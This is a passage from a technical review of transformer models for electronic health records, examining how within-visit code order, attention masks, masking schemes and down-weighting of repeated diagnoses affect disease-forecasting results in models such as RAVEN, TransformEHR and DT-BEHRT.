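| Shuffling visits lowers the score, but retraining restores it | The model relied on order without needing it | Consider a simpler model that ignores order |
| Shuffling visits lowers the score, and retraining doesn't restore it | The order held useful information | Find out whether it reflects illness or paperwork |
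| Shuffling visits lowers the score, but random times don't | The model uses the sequence but not the spacing | Test on outcomes that develop over years |

If shuffling events doesn't change a model's performance, running the same code on a task that requires order can show whether the shuffle works. For example, one can take patients who have two common codes, label each patient by which code came first, and train the model to predict that label. Shuffling should lower its AUROC to about 0.5. If it doesn't, the shuffled data still reveals the order. Real signals can also be used for this check. In *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures for antepartum electronic fetal monitoring analysis* (2025), shuffling lowered the AUROC of every model of fetal monitoring signals, from 0.833 to 0.816 for the least affected and from 0.834 to 0.664 for one of the most affected.

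A model trained only on code counts should otherwise receive the same information as the transformer. Gupta and colleagues trained XGBoost on counts of each code, and it predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.866 for a transformer trained on codes. But the transformer also received test results and times. Removing test results from their language model lowered its AUROC by 0.036 on the same task, so their absence could explain much of the gap. Giving XGBoost a count of each binned test result would make the comparison fairer.

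Even when retraining shows that order held useful information, that information may come from how doctors work, such as ordering kidney tests shortly before recording the first code for kidney disease. Shuffling the visits would scatter those tests and lower the score, and retraining would not restore it. Repeating the comparison without the tests from the months before diagnosis would show how much of the benefit of order remains.

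## Encoding visits so that arbitrary order carries no information

If shuffling the codes within visits changes a model's predictions, its builder can change the encoding so that the listing order doesn't affect them. This requires changing both the input and the training target.

### Why next-token training needs an order

Visit 3 of the invented patient contains diabetes (E11), hypertension (I10), heart failure (I50) and chronic kidney disease (N18). To train a next-token model on this visit, the data pipeline has to choose one of 24 possible orders. Suppose it sorts the diagnoses by ICD code, which gives the order listed here.

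If a model can already predict exactly which four codes the visit will contain, but their order is random, the best it can do is give the correct next code a probability of 1/4, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Its loss for the visit, the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, is ln 24, or 3.18. If the codes are always sorted, the model can reduce this loss to zero by learning the sorting rule. For a visit with 11 codes, about the average in RAVEN's data, the possible reduction is ln(11!), or 17.5.

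Sorting also makes the probabilities hard to interpret. At the start of visit 3, a perfect model gives diabetes a probability of 1 of being the next code and kidney disease a probability of 0, although both are certain to appear in the visit. Kidney disease gets a high probability only after the model has received the visit's other three codes, so that probability is not a forecast from earlier visits alone.

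Redekop, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer*, acknowledge that the artificial order of codes within a visit limits what their next-token model can learn about how those codes relate to each other. They built the model from the records of 2.4 million UCLA Health patients. Their results also suggest that codes compete for the next position. When the model predicted heart failure three months ahead, its top guess at each step found 5.7% of cases. Counting its top 20 guesses raised this to 53.6%, but false positives rose from 0.16% to 10.3%. Much of the difference may reflect real uncertainty about who will fall ill, but a code can also be very likely to appear somewhere in a visit without ever being the most likely next token.

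### Shared positions and visit-level attention

The simplest change to the input is to give all codes recorded at the same time the same position, as BEHRT and RAVEN do. Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2023), in *Hospitalization Length of Stay Prediction using Patient Event Sequences*, did this for emergency patients at a Danish hospital. They point out that nurses often take several measurements and enter them later, and that one blood sample can supply many tests, so the true order may be unknown or nonexistent. Their transformer predicted stays of more than two days with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for a random forest. They did not train the model with ordinary positions for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether sharing positions helped.

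In a BERT-style model, shared positions are enough to remove the order within a visit. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) proves the property behind this:

Enc(*PZ*) = *P* Enc(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the input with one row per token, *P* is a reordering of the rows, and Enc is the transformer encoder. Shuffling the input rows shuffles the output rows in the same way and changes nothing else. This holds only if the rows contain no information about their position in the list and every token can attend to every other.

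A GPT-style model does not meet the second requirement. Its causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to tokens earlier in the list, so the listing order affects the result even when the positions are the same. For example, *MOTOR* (Steinberg, Fries and colleagues, 2023) took each event's position from the patient's age but kept an ordinary causal mask, so reordering events with the same timestamp can still change the model's output.

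RAVEN solves this by applying the mask between visits instead of between tokens. A token in visit *v* can attend to every token in visits 1 to *v*, but to none in later visits. The table shows how this affects the hypertension code at the invented patient's visit 2, with the codes in the order used so far.

| Attention | Codes that the hypertension token at visit 2 can use |
|---|---|
| Causal by token | All of visit 1, plus diabetes and hypertension from visit 2 |
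| Causal by visit | All of visits 1 and 2 |
| Two-way | All of visits 1, 2 and 3 |

Treating a whole visit as unordered discards too much information when the visit is a long hospital stay. Whether an antibiotic came before or after a blood culture may matter, and the timestamps may show which came first. In that case, it is better to group events by timestamp, as Hansen and colleagues did, and apply the mask between those groups.

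Truncating long records can make the input depend on listing order again. Gao and colleagues limited RAVEN's input to 512 tokens. If a pipeline truncates a record at such a limit in the middle of a visit, which of that visit's codes are kept depends on the order in which they were listed. Truncating between visits avoids this.

Researchers can check the encoding before training by shuffling the codes within each visit and comparing the network's predictions, which should agree up to rounding error. This is a stricter standard than the near-perfect label agreement that Rupp and colleagues reported, and it requires no labels.

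### Targets without an order

Visit-level attention does not work with ordinary next-token training, so the training target has to change too. At visit 2, the model would have to predict heart failure from the hypertension token. But that token can already attend to heart failure, so the model could copy the answer.

**Next-visit prediction.** RAVEN's training target is the whole following visit. Let *y_k* be 1 if code *k* appears at the next visit and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p_k* be the predicted probability. Before any weighting of repeated codes, the loss is

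L = − Σ [*y_k* log *p_k* + (1 − *y_k*) log(1 − *p_k*)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The order of the codes appears nowhere in this formula.

The drawback is that the model predicts each code separately. Suppose a patient's next visit will show either a heart attack or acid reflux, with equal probability and never both. The correct prediction is 0.5 for each, but sampling the two codes independently produces both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. This matters when simulating a patient's future, though not when estimating the risk of one disease at the next visit. Gao and colleagues say the best way to generate long trajectories with this method is still unclear. The target also records only whether a code appears, so five glucose results in the same bin during one visit count once.

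**A set loss.** A model can also keep predicting one code at a time but get credit for any code that is still missing from the visit. At step *t*, let *U_t* be the set of codes still to be predicted. The target distribution is

*q_t*(*x*) = 1/|*U_t*| if *x* is in *U_t*, and 0 otherwise

and the loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's prediction, −(1/|*U_t*|) Σ log *p*(*x*), summed over the codes in *U_t*. For visit 3, the targets are as follows.

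| Codes already given | Ordinary next-token target | Set-loss target |
|---|---|---|
| None | Diabetes | 1/4 for each of the four codes |
| Diabetes | Hypertension | 1/3 each for hypertension, heart failure and kidney disease |
| Diabetes, hypertension | Heart failure | 1/2 each for heart failure and kidney disease |
| Diabetes, hypertension, heart failure | Kidney disease | Kidney disease |

Kidney disease now has a target of 1/4 at the start of the visit, where ordinary training gave it zero. But if the pipeline still supplies the earlier codes in sorted order, the model can use the sorting rule to narrow down the remaining codes. The order also affects how much each code counts in training. Kidney disease is in the target at all four steps, for a total weight of 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or 2.08, while diabetes has a total weight of only 0.25. Shuffling the codes each time the model trains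 on the visit solves both problems and gives each code an average weight of 1.

Shuffling the codes within each visit during training also works with the ordinary next-token loss. If the order is random, each remaining code is equally likely to come next, so over many shuffles the average target is the same as in the set loss. The training signal is noisier because each pass shows only one order. The invented patient's three visits allow 3! × 3! × 4! = 864 sequences, and one visit with 11 codes allows almost 40 million, so a model will see only a small sample of the orders.

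Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memorize and Rank*, used this approach to fine-tune language models to predict the diagnoses at the next hospital visit. They kept the visits in order but shuffled the codes within each visit, making several copies of each patient's history and of the target visit. They then trained on every pairing of a history copy with a target copy. On MIMIC-III, their best model's top 20 predictions included 49.0% of the diagnoses, against 41.3% for the best earlier model. They removed other parts of the method one at a time, including a loss based on the ICD hierarchy, but did not remove the shuffling, so its contribution to the gain is unknown.

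*Data augmentation method for modeling health records* (2024) describes a more limited shuffle, which reorders codes only within each type and keeps diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions in a fixed order. That order makes sense if a doctor diagnoses first and treats afterwards. It also lets a model predict a prescription from a diagnosis made at the same visit, which is useful for modeling treatment but doesn't help forecast the visit.

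### When attention reaches the future

For next-visit prediction, codes can safely attend to other codes in the same visit, but letting them attend to later visits creates a much worse shortcut. Steinberg and colleagues report that models with fully connected attention quickly learned to use future information to predict the past, then failed on real data. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

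If a model has to predict visit 2 from its output at visit 1, but its attention can reach visit 2, it can copy the heart failure code from there instead of predicting it. As with misdated diagnosis codes, testing on held-out patients would not expose the leak. In live use, the model could not copy the code because visit 2 would not have happened yet.

A mask that covers only some tokens can still let information from later visits reach earlier ones. Suppose the separator after visit 1 can attend only to visit 1, but the codes of visit 1 can attend to the whole record. In the first layer, the vector for pneumonia, a code in visit 1, takes in information about heart failure from visit 2. In the second layer, the separator gets that information by attending to pneumonia. The mask must therefore cover every token in every layer. One can test it by changing the codes of visit 3 and checking that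 all outputs at visits 1 and 2 stay the same.

Two-way attention is still safe if the input ends at the prediction time and the outcome comes later. A BERT-style model fine-tuned on records cut off at that time cannot attend to future events. Gao and colleagues' masked baseline worked this way, and its mean AUROC over the seven diseases was 0.767 at two years and 0.757 at five, close to RAVEN's 0.780 and 0.752. The baseline had the advantage of separate fine-tuning for each disease, which confounds the comparison between the two kinds of attention, but the result shows that two-way attention can support good forecasts.

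When a model without a causal mask runs once over a complete record, its output at each visit may contain information from later visits, so that output is not a valid forecast for that day. A valid evaluation has to cut the record at each prediction date and rerun the model, whereas a model with a causal mask can make a forecast at every visit in a single run.

Masked pretraining deliberately lets the model use later visits, so a high score on that task doesn't show that the model can forecast. Any other information attached to a masked code also needs to be checked for clues to the answer. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which pretrains a bidirectional model on disease histories, adds embeddings for each disease's ICD chapter and block. It removes these embeddings when it masks a disease, because they would otherwise reveal which group the disease belongs to.

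### What RAVEN's comparison proves

Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on these choices. They compared RAVEN with next-token models that used the same tokenizer and vocabulary. The ordinary next-token model received each visit in a fixed order, with demographics and diagnoses before laboratory tests and drugs. Another version used the set loss. The table gives AUROC for new disease at the two-year horizon.

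| Disease | RAVEN | Ordinary next-token | Next-token with set loss | Change from set loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 0.789 | 0.687 | 0.704 | +0.017 |
| Knee osteoarthritis | 0.726 | 0.627 | 0.672 | +0.045 |
| COPD | 0.691 | 0.544 | 0.629 | +0.085 |
| Heart failure | 0.857 | 0.708 | 0.733 | +0.025 |
| Heart attack | 0.793 | 0.603 | 0.579 | −0.024 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.693 | 0.496 | 0.494 | −0.002 |
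| Prostate cancer | 0.910 | 0.828 | 0.820 | −0.008 |
| Mean | 0.780 | 0.642 | 0.662 | +0.020 |

RAVEN outperforms the ordinary model by a large margin, 0.138, but the two differ in much more than how they treat order. Gao and colleagues also trained RAVEN without its recurrence-aware loss, and we can use that version to split the gap into three steps.

| Step | Mean AUROC | What changes |
|---|---|---|
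| Ordinary next-token to set loss | 0.642 to 0.662 | The target within each visit |
| Set loss to unweighted RAVEN | 0.662 to 0.772 | Attention, handling of time, target and method of estimating risk |
| Unweighted to weighted RAVEN | 0.772 to 0.780 | Less weight on repeated codes |

The weighting of repeated codes explains very little of the gap. Most of the gap comes from the middle step, where several things change at once.

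One of them is how the models estimate risk. The two next-token models simulate 64 futures for each patient in three-month steps, and the estimated risk is the share of futures in which the disease appears during the forecast period. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) treats turning next-token predictions into this kind of probability as a separate problem. A two-year forecast takes eight steps, and each sampled step becomes input for the next, so early mistakes can build up. RAVEN instead makes a single prediction for a visit placed two years ahead.

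With 64 futures, a patient's estimated risk can take only 65 values, which is too coarse for rare diseases. Pancreatic cancer was the outcome in 0.05% of cases, so an accurate model would produce it in an average of 0.03 of a patient's 64 futures. Nearly everyone would tie at zero, which helps explain why both next-token models scored about 0.5. Leaving this disease out barely changes how the models compare, with means of 0.794 for RAVEN, 0.666 for the ordinary model and 0.690 with the set loss.

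Gao and colleagues also varied the number of simulated futures from 4 to 256 for five diseases. Performance largely levelled off by 32 to 64, and even with 256 the best next-token model stayed below RAVEN on every disease. They ran this test only at the five-year horizon, where the outcomes are about four times as common as at two years, so sampling noise could matter more at the shorter horizon. More samples can't correct errors that build up within each simulated future.

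*Memorize and Rank* gives separate evidence that accuracy depends on how predictions are produced. With ordinary next-token training, ranking all diagnoses by their probability of being the first code generated found 4 percentage points more of the true diagnoses than generating codes one by one. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the confusing order of codes within visits. When they trained with their own losses, generating codes one by one was better by about 3 points. Part of RAVEN's lead may come from using a single prediction, but these results don't show how much.

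RAVEN's single prediction estimates what the next visit would contain if it took place in two years, whereas the simulations estimate whether the disease appears at any time in the second year. RAVEN's score is therefore not a true cumulative risk. The chance of having developed a disease can't fall with time, but when Gao and colleagues used RAVEN to forecast one to five years ahead, the score fell from one year to the next in 16% to 33% of steps, depending on the disease. RAVEN can still rank patients well.

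The step from 0.642 to 0.662 is a better test of order, because both models predict one token at a time and estimate risk by simulation. Even this gain is uncertain, because COPD accounts for more than 60% of it and the mean gain over the other six diseases is only 0.009. COPD is also the only disease for which the two models' 95% intervals do not overlap (0.509–0.578 and 0.599–0.661). The mean gain at five years is similar (0.021), and prediction again improves most for COPD, while it gets worse for heart attack.

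Differences between training runs could account for some of the gain. RAVEN scored a mean of 0.771 when trained on a quarter of the data and 0.764 when trained on half. More data should not make a model worse, so changes of nearly 0.01 may be noise. The set loss probably helps for some diseases, but the evidence for a general benefit is weak. If Gao and colleagues kept the codes in a fixed order when training with the set loss, removing order completely may also help more than the comparison shows.

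To isolate the effect of order, one could train a second version of RAVEN with the same next-visit target, loss weights and single prediction, but with separate positions and a token-by-token causal mask within each visit. Any difference larger than the variation between repeated runs would come from how the model handles order within visits. A third version with the same mask but freshly shuffled codes would show whether any harm came from the listing order or from preventing codes from attending to the rest of their visit. Gao and colleagues have released the training code, so other groups could run this experiment on their own records.

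## Masking and down-weighting repeated codes in pretraining

An encoding that ignores the order of codes within visits still lets a model copy an old diagnosis from one visit to another. Pretraining can discourage this copying by hiding repeated codes from the input, so that there is nothing to copy, or by giving them less weight in the training loss. Experiments so far show at most a small improvement in predicting new disease with either method.

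### What each masking scheme leaves visible

The three masking schemes differ in how much of the record they hide at once.

| Scheme | Example of what it hides | Copies still visible |
|---|---|---|
| Token masking | Diabetes at visit 2 | Diabetes at visits 1 and 3 |
| Visit masking | All of visit 2 | Diabetes and hypertension at visits 1 and 3, heart failure at visit 3 |
| Global code masking | Diabetes at every visit | None |

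Suppose token masking hides each entry independently with probability *r*, and a code occurs *n* times in the record. When the model has to restore one occurrence, the other *n* − 1 are all hidden too with probability *r*^(*n* − 1). The chance that at least one copy is still visible is therefore

1 − *r*^(*n* − 1)

Diabetes occurs three times in the invented patient's record. With *r* = 0.15, when one diabetes code is hidden, the probability that at least one of the other two is visible is 1 − 0.15², or 97.75%.

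| Masking rate | Code occurs twice | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 97.75% | 99.95% |
| 20% | 80% | 96% | 99.84% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 93.75% |

BEHRT used the 15% rate in 2019, and *Multimodal BEHRT* (2025), a model of breast cancer prognosis, still masks 15% of tokens. The masked baseline that Gao and colleagues compared with RAVEN used 20%. The true chance of a visible copy is slightly higher in models such as BEHRT and *Med-BERT* (2021), which follow the original BERT rule of leaving one in ten of the selected codes unchanged. Only 13.5% of entries are then hidden, which raises the chance for diabetes to 98.2%.

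In the invented record of ten entries, two codes occur three times each, one occurs twice, and two occur once. At a 15% masking rate, a masked entry has a visible copy about 76% of the time on average, so a model could predict about that share of masked entries by copying. The deletion test can show whether it does.

Raising the masking rate is a poor solution. A 50% chance of hiding both of the other diabetes codes requires masking 71% of the record. For a code that occurs ten times, the rate would have to be 93%, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from.

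Visit masking doesn't prevent copying either. If the model can see visits on both sides of the hidden one, it can copy eight of the ten entries from another visit. Hiding the whole visit may even encourage copying, because it removes the other clues from that visit. A model trained with token masking could infer diabetes at visit 2 partly from the heart failure code beside it, but with visit masking it has to rely on other visits, where the easiest clue is often the diabetes code itself.

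Global code masking hides every copy of a code, so the model has to infer diabetes from other conditions, such as the kidney disease at visit 3. However, it hides only exact matches. If one visit lists type 2 diabetes without complications and the next lists it with kidney complications, masking the first code leaves the second visible. Masking related diagnosis codes as a group would hide both. Drugs such as metformin also indicate diabetes, but a medical model should learn the links between drugs and diseases.

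Like other masked pretraining, global masking does not train a model to forecast. A model that uses the kidney disease at visit 3 to recover the masked diabetes code is inferring a cause from its later complication, so it has to learn forecasting during fine-tuning.

### Visit masking in TransformEHR

*TransformEHR* (Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of visit masking. The model was pretrained on the diagnoses and demographics of 6.5 million patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. An encoder reads the earlier visits, and a decoder generates the codes of the masked visit one at a time, starting with the primary diagnosis. The decoder therefore depends on the priority ranking of the codes, and this kind of ordering can carry information from billing.

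Yang and colleagues call this visit masking, but their model forecast each visit from the ones before it, predicting visit 2 from visit 1, visit 3 from visits 1 and 2, and so on. This keeps later visits out of the input, but five of the seven codes at the invented patient's visits 2 and 3 still have an earlier copy. The researchers also dropped 15% of visits at random from each input to stop the model memorizing the data, but this rarely removes every earlier copy of a code. For example, when the model predicts visit 3, both earlier visits would be missing only 2.25% of the time.

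To test the masking scheme, they trained two encoder-decoder models, one with visit masking and one with code masking, and compared how well each predicted the diagnoses at a future visit. AUROC was 2.5% to 3.0% higher with visit masking (95% interval). The controlled comparison is useful, but it favors visit masking because that model was trained on the test task throughout pretraining. The gain may come from that match rather than from any change in how much the model copies.

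Another comparison, of the complete TransformEHR with a BERT model pretrained on the same patients, reports results separately for recurrent and new disease. The table shows the average AUROCs across ten common conditions, including diabetes, depression and low back pain.

| Type of case | BERT | TransformEHR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.838 | 0.869 | 0.031 |
| New onset | 0.780 | 0.813 | 0.033 |

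TransformEHR seems to be a better model overall. Its predictions improved almost equally for new onsets and recurrent disease, and the gap between the two barely narrowed. If the new design had mainly discouraged copying, predictions should have improved much more for new onsets.

TransformEHR also did better than BERT on a task where copying could not help. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned both models to predict a first diagnosis of pancreatic cancer 12 to 36 months after the last visit, in patients with no earlier cancer. AUROC was 0.820 for TransformEHR and 0.792 for BERT. The models differ in architecture and in how they represent time as well as in masking, so the improvement cannot be attributed to visit masking alone.

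### How DT-BEHRT hides a code everywhere

*DT-BEHRT*, published in March 2026, gives two reasons for using global code masking. Timestamps within a visit may not show the true order of events, and repeated codes across visits "may create shortcuts". Only the second reason favors global masking over BEHRT's token masking, because BEHRT already ignores the order of diagnoses within a visit.

The procedure works as follows:

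1. List the distinct codes in the patient's whole trajectory, separately for diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests and procedures.
2. Within each type, select codes at random at a fixed rate. The developers seem to have tried rates of 50%, 60% and 70%, far above the usual 15%.
3. Hide every occurrence of each selected code.
4. Run the network and combine its outputs into one vector for the patient.
5. Predict the full set of hidden codes from that vector, with a separate output layer for each type.

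The patient vector joins a summary of the whole sequence to a weighted mix of two other kinds of summary. One kind covers the diagnoses in a single ICD chapter, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and the other covers a single visit. If *h* is the patient vector, the predicted probabilities for code type *τ* are

*P_τ* = σ(Linear_*τ*(*h*))

where Linear_*τ* is that type's output layer and σ turns each score into a probability. The loss is

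L_mask = (1/4) Σ BCE(*P_τ*, *Y_τ*)

where the sum runs over the four types, *Y_τ* marks the hidden codes, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as in next-visit prediction.

Suppose the procedure masks diabetes and pneumonia among the invented patient's five diagnoses. The input still contains hypertension at all three visits, heart failure at two and kidney disease at one. The model has to predict the two missing diseases, but not where in the record they belong. Diabetes counts once in the loss even though it occurred three times, so chronic diseases no longer dominate training because they are recorded more often.

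As the formula is written, *Y_τ* is 1 only for hidden codes, so predicting hypertension, which is visible, counts as an error. This discourages copying more directly than hiding the codes does, but it also makes the output the probability that a code is missing from the input rather than a forecast of any visit. The developers fine-tune the model before using it for prediction.

DT-BEHRT creates a summary for an ICD chapter only if the patient has enough different diagnoses in it, and that summary can attend only to diagnoses from its own chapter. Determining the summaries and their attention links from the unmasked record could reveal which chapter a masked diagnosis came from. The published pseudocode masks the codes first, which should prevent this. Similar networks should also mask codes before computing anything else from them.

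### Why the ablation doesn't test the shortcut

An ablation removes parts of a model to find out what each contributes. The table gives AUPRC in percent for five versions of DT-BEHRT. "Extra modules" are the chapter and visit summaries, and a long stay lasts more than seven days. The full model adds a second pretraining task, predicting the ICD chapter of each hidden diagnosis.

| Dataset and task | No pretraining | Global masking alone | Extra modules, no pretraining | Extra modules and global masking | Full model |
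|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, death in hospital | 80.04 | 82.21 | 81.65 | 83.70 | 84.50 |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 82.43 | 84.22 | 83.52 | 85.05 | 85.00 |
| MIMIC-III, readmission | 67.77 | 69.94 | 69.22 | 69.84 | 69.62 |
| MIMIC-IV, death in hospital | 69.86 | 74.07 | 74.33 | 76.16 | 78.35 |
| MIMIC-IV, long stay | 73.33 | 75.07 | 74.18 | 74.32 | 74.78 |
| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 83.61 | 83.86 | 84.28 | 84.70 | 84.85 |

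Pretraining with global masking raised the average score in all 12 comparisons with models that had no pretraining, six with the extra modules and six without. The gains ranged from 0.14 to 4.21 points, and the smaller ones are within the variation between runs. This is good evidence that pretraining helps, but ordinary token masking might have produced the same gains. No version of DT-BEHRT was pretrained with ordinary token masking, so the claim that global masking removes a shortcut remains untested.

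The comparison with older models doesn't isolate the effect of masking. Med-BERT, which was designed around token masking, had an AUPRC of 75.28 for death in MIMIC-III, about nine points below the full DT-BEHRT. But the simplest version of DT-BEHRT scored 80.04 without pretraining, so about half of the difference has nothing to do with masking.

The datasets also contain few repeated codes to mask. Patients averaged 1.21 visits in MIMIC-III and 1.39 in MIMIC-IV. Since every patient has at least one visit, at most 21% of MIMIC-III patients and 39% of MIMIC-IV patients had more than one. DT-BEHRT treats each visit as a set, so a code can't repeat within a visit. For at least 79% of MIMIC-III patients, masking every occurrence of a code is therefore the same as masking it once. A dataset with long trajectories, such as RAVEN's, would be a much better test of masking every occurrence.

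Better scores for predicting death and long stays may also partly reflect better use of codes that leak the outcome. The DT-BEHRT paper limits drugs to those prescribed in the first 24 hours of each visit, but states no such limit for diagnoses, procedures or laboratory tests. Most patients had only one visit, so their input must have come from the same stay as the outcome. It probably included diagnoses that coders assigned after discharge, such as cardiac arrest.

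The developers also fine-tuned the model to predict 18 groups of conditions at the next hospital visit within a year. This task is closer to forecasting disease, but the scores don't separate new conditions from recurring ones. On MIMIC-III, chronic kidney disease and sepsis were about equally common, at 12.4% and 11.7% of cases, but AUPRC was 77.2 for kidney disease and 36.3 for sepsis. Chronic kidney disease persists and its code recurs, so a model that copied earlier codes would show this pattern, but so would a model that had learned how the two diseases behave.

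One result from this task does fit the shortcut hypothesis. Averaged over the 18 conditions, DT-BEHRT beat the better of two rival models by 0.2 points on all MIMIC-III patients and by 4.5 points on those with at least three visits. On MIMIC-IV, the leads were 1.1 and 3.1 points. A remedy for repetition should help most when patients have several visits, but so should the module that links a patient's visits. The developers didn't run the ablation on this task, so the two effects can't be separated.

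A direct test would train the DT-BEHRT network twice, once with global masking and once with token masking. Both versions should hide the same share of entries and predict the hidden codes from the patient vector. Scoring them only on new diagnoses in patients with many visits would show whether hiding every copy of a code matters.

### Giving repeated codes less weight

RAVEN leaves the whole history in the input and changes the loss instead. Rajamohan and colleagues introduced this recurrence-aware loss in 2025, and Gao and colleagues tested it on more diseases. If code *k* appears at the next visit, its term in the loss gets the weight

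*w* = max(λ^*c*, *w*_min)

where *c* is the number of times the code has already occurred in the patient's history, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and *w*_min is a floor that stops the weight from vanishing. Codes that don't appear at the next visit keep a weight of 1. With λ = 1, every code counts equally.

When the model predicts the invented patient's visit 3, diabetes and hypertension have each occurred twice, heart failure once and kidney disease never. The weights below ignore the floor.

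| λ | Diabetes | Hypertension | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Kidney disease's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | 73% |

At λ = 0.5, the setting in RAVEN's main results, kidney disease rises from a quarter of the positive weight to half.

The rule applies to every kind of token, including laboratory results and drugs. A glucose result that falls in the same bin as the previous one gets less weight, although a stable result can matter to a doctor. The formula also does not account for time. If the invented patient caught pneumonia again five years after visit 1, the new infection would get half the weight of a first one.

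### The bias this creates

Reducing the weight of a repeated code only when it appears makes the model underestimate how likely it is to appear. Suppose a code has a true probability *p* of appearing at the next visit, and the model predicts *q*. The expected loss for that code is

−[*wp* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *wp*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), and solving for *q* gives

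*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

For diabetes at visit 3, take *p* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.25. The best prediction under this loss is 0.225/0.325, or 0.69.

The bias grows with every repeat. The predicted odds are *q*/(1 − *q*) = *w* × *p*/(1 − *p*), so at λ = 0.5 each earlier occurrence halves them. Without the floor *w*_min, a code with a true probability of 0.9 would get a prediction below 0.01 after ten occurrences. The value of *w*_min therefore matters a great deal for patients with long records, but neither paper lists it among its training settings, so anyone reproducing the method would need to look for it in the released code.

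If a task requires the probability of a recurring code, one can recover it from the prediction:

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *w*(1 − *q*))

In practice this is only approximate, because a trained model doesn't reach the exact minimum of its loss. A single recalibration curve for each disease would not be enough to correct the bias, because the bias depends on how often each patient has had the code.

Another option is to apply the weight whether or not the repeated code appears. The expected loss for that code is then *w* times the ordinary loss, and its minimum stays at *q* = *p*. Repeated codes would still have less influence on training, but the weighting would not bias their predicted probabilities. Neither paper compares this version with the original.

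For a code that the patient has never had, *c* is 0 and the weight is 1, so the recurrence-aware loss does not change the best prediction. A model with unlimited data and capacity would therefore predict new diseases no better with this loss. Any gain must come from the limited data and capacity of actual models, which might learn more about new diseases if repeated ones took up less of their training.

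### Earlier flags without better ranking

The loss affects the on-time ratio, which is higher when a model flags more patients by their first recorded onset. Gao and colleagues found that the ratio nearly doubled for heart attack as λ fell from 1 to 0.25, and rose by similar amounts for knee osteoarthritis, heart failure and COPD. AUPRC over all events, including recurring ones, tended to fall. Rajamohan and colleagues had earlier found the same trade-off in a larger model, where precision and recall for dementia and pancreatic cancer fell as the on-time ratio rose.

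The bias alone could produce both results, so they may not reflect a trade-off between repeating old diagnoses and finding new ones. The bias lowers the scores of recurring codes, and having fewer late flags can by itself raise the ratio. The bias can also lower the threshold for a flag, as the following invented example shows.

| Patient | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six earlier heart failure codes, true probability 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
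| No earlier heart failure code, true probability 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At λ = 1, a threshold of 0.5 flags the first patient and misses the second. At λ = 0.5, the threshold has to drop to about 0.12 to flag the first patient. This lower threshold also flags the second patient, and the flag counts as on time if that patient later develops heart failure. But the model has learned nothing new about the second patient, and the lower threshold also flags every healthy patient with a score of 0.15. Such a shift is plausible because Gao and colleagues chose each threshold by its F1 score on the validation patients.

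The onset test avoids this problem because it drops patients who already have the disease and because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The table gives RAVEN's AUROC at four values of λ. The means for λ = 0.25 and 0.75 are calculated from the published results for each disease.

| Disease and horizon | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, 2 years | 0.772 | 0.766 | 0.789 | 0.781 |
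| Knee osteoarthritis, 2 years | 0.706 | 0.711 | 0.726 | 0.722 |
| COPD, 2 years | 0.692 | 0.686 | 0.691 | 0.687 |
| Heart failure, 2 years | 0.856 | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.854 |
| Heart attack, 2 years | 0.775 | 0.790 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| Pancreatic cancer, 2 years | 0.692 | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.676 |
| Prostate cancer, 2 years | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.911 |
| Mean of all seven, 2 years | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.775 |
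| Mean of all seven, 5 years | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.748 |

At λ = 0.5, the mean AUROC gain was 0.008 at two years and 0.001 at five. The on-time ratios for heart failure and COPD rose markedly, but their two-year AUROCs hardly changed, and the five-year AUROC for heart failure fell from 0.830 to 0.821. At least for these two diseases, the earlier flags did not come from better ranking of the patients who would fall ill.

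The evidence of a real benefit is strongest for knee osteoarthritis. Its AUROC rose by about 0.02 at both horizons, and the 95% intervals for λ = 1 and λ = 0.5 do not overlap at either. Dementia and heart attack improved by nearly as much at two years, but their intervals overlap. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which could account for changes of nearly 0.01. Dementia's AUROC changed unevenly, from 0.772 to 0.766 to 0.789, which suggests some of this variation.

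Strong down-weighting may harm the prediction of pancreatic cancer, but the evidence is weak. At five years, the AUROC was 0.663 (interval 0.572 to 0.748) at λ = 1 and 0.617 (interval 0.523 to 0.721) at λ = 0.25. Gao and colleagues suggest that such a rare disease needs all the available signal, including patterns of recurrence. However, mild down-weighting at λ = 0.75 gave the highest score, 0.698, and chance could explain all of these differences because the test had only 39 patients with the disease.

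Results on EHRSHOT, which contains Stanford records, give little reason to expect the benefit of down-weighting to extend to other hospitals. Gao and colleagues applied three versions of RAVEN to EHRSHOT's six new-diagnosis tasks without further training. The version with no down-weighting had the highest AUROC on four: lupus, high blood lipids, hypertension and celiac disease. The version with λ = 0.5 was best for heart attack, and the version with λ = 0.25 was best for pancreatic cancer (0.786, against 0.753 with no down-weighting), which reverses the pattern at NYU Langone.

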